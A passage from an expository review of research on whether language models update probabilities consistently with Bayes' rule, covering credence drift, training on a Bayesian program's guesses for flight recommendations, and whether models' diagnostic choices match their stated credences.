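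Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a machine has a credence of 0.5 that a fault exists, and it thinks a test is right 99% of the time when the test is really right 80% of the time. After a positive result, exact conditionalisation raises the credence to 0.99. A cautious rule that raises it only to 0.85 breaks Bayes' rule but comes closer to the correct value of 0.80. A model can therefore improve its decisions by departing from Bayes' rule, although correcting its assumptions would be better.

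Larger and more capable models also seem to update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this pattern in models from five families, all trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

### Credences that drift without evidence

A model's credences can also change without it learning anything about the world. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers visible. Its probabilities may rise in some runs and fall in others, but if the model is coherent, their average over many runs should stay at its starting value, as van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires.

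The average moved noticeably during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues greatly reduced this drift by starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently. Further training also reduced it, without making the model less accurate. A steady average is necessary for coherence but not sufficient.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn to update from examples. A model had to recommend one of three flights to a simulated user, who then said which one they preferred. After five rounds, a good assistant should have a fair idea of how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. With only 624 possible users, a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly.

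Most models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, hardly improved after the first round. Without special training, models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open models on example conversations. In some examples the assistant always knew the user's choice, and in others it made the exact program's best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds. This table shows how often each assistant chose the right flight:

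| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The guesses were better training material than the correct answers, probably because they show what a reasonable assistant would choose with limited evidence. The benefit carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. All the models in this study are now old, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones may need less of this training if they can reason and run code.

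### Whether choices match stated credences

Researchers have measured how models handle paradoxes and, separately, how they update on new evidence, but no published experiment seems to combine the two. In a simple experiment of this kind, researchers would ask a model for its credence in the probabilistic liar, tell it what it had answered, ask again, and offer it a bet.

Some experiments connect models' ordinary credences with their choices. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models' updates departed greatly from Bayes' rule. Models also sometimes kept an answer in which they had low confidence but abandoned one in which they had more.

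In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation about the same patient, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. These models date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

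Yamin and colleagues did not need to know a model's utilities. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about a patient's condition, the model's choice should provide no further information about it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of illness but diagnoses only some of them as ill, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its choices must then reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

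Every model showed some discrepancy of this kind on all four sets of patients, but it was small for the strongest models. Taking the model's choice into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Choices also mostly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, with only one clear violation in 16 combinations of model and patient group.

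Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent. For example, a model's credence that a patient is ill should equal the average of its credences given each possible value of an unknown detail, weighted by how probable it thinks each value is. All the models departed from this rule, usually by much more than a simple statistical program did. The models whose choices best matched their credences were not always the most coherent. A language model can therefore act much as a utility-maximising controller would, even when its credences break the probability axioms.
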